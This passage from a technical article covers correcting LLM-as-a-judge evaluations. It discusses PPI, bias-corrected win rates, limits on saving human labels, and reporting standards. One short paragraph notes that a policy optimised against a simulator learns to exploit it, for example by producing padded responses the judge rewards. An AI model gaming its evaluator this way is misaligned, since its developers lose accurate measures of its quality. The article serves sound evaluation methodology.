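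Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that tolerates one kind of mismatch. Let q₁ be the share of human-judged wins that the simulator also counts as wins, and q₀ the share of human-judged losses that it counts as losses. The corrected win rate is

(simulator's win rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

This works even if the policy wins more often in one set of pairs than in the other, as long as q₀ and q₁ are the same in both. In the example, q₁ is 87% and q₀ is 60%, so the formula gives about 56%. But the margin of error is ±8 points, nearly twice PPI's. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has the lower variance in large samples.

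Optimization can also change q₀ and q₁, which the correction assumes are constant. A policy that learns to exploit the simulator produces more bad responses that the simulator accepts, which lowers q₀. Labels collected before optimization are therefore unreliable for this correction too.

Correcting the final score does not fix a policy trained on the wrong labels. If the simulator rewarded padding during training, PPI may lower the policy's estimated win rate from 66% to 58%, but the responses will still contain padding. PPI also cannot turn simulated training labels into human ones, so although it can make human judging cheaper in the third and fourth designs, the fourth still needs its 16,000 human labels for training.

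### How many human labels a judge can save

The possible saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and people's. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that for win-or-lose verdicts and randomly sampled labels, no unbiased method can increase the effective number of human labels by more than a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

This limit holds even if the judge's verdicts are free and unlimited. The table shows the limit for several judges, including the two from the earlier example that each agreed with people 80% of the time.

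| Judge | ρ | Largest possible factor |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator in the PPI example | 0.49 | 1.3 |
| 80% agreement, errors split evenly | 0.60 | 1.6 |
| 80% agreement, all errors favor one method | 0.65 | 1.75 |
| Best judge in *Judge's Verdict* | 0.88 | 4.4 |
| Judge needed for a tenfold saving | 0.95 | 10 |

After correction, a judge whose errors all favor one method is slightly more useful than one whose errors favor neither. PPI can subtract a constant bias, so only the unpredictable part of the error increases the number of human labels needed. The 0.88 comes from Han and colleagues, who gave their judges the correct answers, so preference judges will rarely match it.

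Dorner and colleagues also prove that a judge can at most double the value of human labels when it agrees with the true verdicts no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. For example, this limit applies when a judge agrees with people on 75% of pairs and the policy wins 80% of its comparisons. With GPT-4 judging MT-Bench, the largest possible gain was less than double for every model they tested. Larger gains are possible when judging is much easier than the task or when the evaluated model is weak. These limits apply to labels for measuring performance, so they aren't evidence against a tenfold reduction in training labels.

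*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) turns the same relationship into a planning rule. To match the precision of n* human ratings, a study needs at least n*(1 − ρ²) human ratings plus a large number of judge ratings. If ρ² is 0.7, 65 human ratings and 2,000 judge ratings match the precision of 200 human ratings. With the simulator in the PPI example, for which ρ² is 0.24, the number of human comparisons required by the power calculation would fall only from 1,530 to about 1,160. An experimenter has to estimate ρ² from a pilot study, and if the estimate is too high, the main study will have too few human labels.

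Arawjo recommends a judge with a ρ² of at least 0.4, which gave an effective gain of about 1.5 times in simulations, and advises against using one below 0.2. At least 30 human labels per condition are advisable, and the accompanying software does not apply the correction with fewer than 15. These are minimums for the statistical method to work, and detecting a five-point difference takes many more labels.

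Adding a real judge's scores can fail to improve precision. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none made their correction more precise than human votes alone. If a judge is equally accurate on wins and losses, their correction can't beat human votes at any win rate unless that accuracy is at least 85%. GPT-4.1-mini met the requirement on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of model judges for occupational tasks, found that adding the judges' scores to human ratings made confidence intervals 1% to 12% wider. Choosing the judge's weight from the data, as *PPI++* does, didn't consistently help.

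Reward models need particular care because their scores aren't on the same scale as human verdicts. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) estimates human win rates on Frick and colleagues' preference data, and found that using the raw scores was considerably worse than ignoring them. Rescaling the scores helped. In one test, the raw scores had an average squared prediction error of 0.47, while predicting 50% for every pair would have given at most 0.25. A rescaling fitted to 100 human labels reduced the error to 0.20.

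Other methods try to place the human labels where they help most. Kim assigns more of them to kinds of response that the judge predicts poorly. In the calculations, this saved up to 12.9% of human ratings when the judge's accuracy varied greatly, but barely 2% when it varied moderately. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) lets the experimenter check the results repeatedly and stop once they are precise enough. In simulations, its intervals remained valid even when all the judges failed together on about 8% of items, because their validity depends on random human audits, not on accurate judges.

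Adding judges isn't always worthwhile, because the experimenter has to use the same few human labels to learn how much weight to give each judge. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) therefore treats panel size as a choice to validate against the available labels.

### What to report

Arawjo provides a checklist for studies that mix human and model judges. A simulated label-efficiency study needs much of the same information, along with details about training:

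- **The simulator:** its exact version and prompt, whether it samples its labels, and whether it also chose settings or scored the final policies.
- **All labels:** the number used for training, tuning and choosing checkpoints, including any ties or unusable answers that the experimenter discarded.
- **The ratio:** its value at several win rates, with an interval that includes variation between training runs. Extrapolated values should be separate from measured ones.
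- **Sensitivity:** the range of ratios across simulators and noise levels.
- **Human checks:** who the raters were, what instructions they received, how the experimenter sampled the pairs, and how often the raters agreed. Narayanan's expert and crowd panels both gave reliable average ratings, yet the same judge matched only the experts.
- **Corrected scores:** the win rate before and after correction for each policy, the number of human labels behind it, and the judge's correlation with people on that policy's responses.
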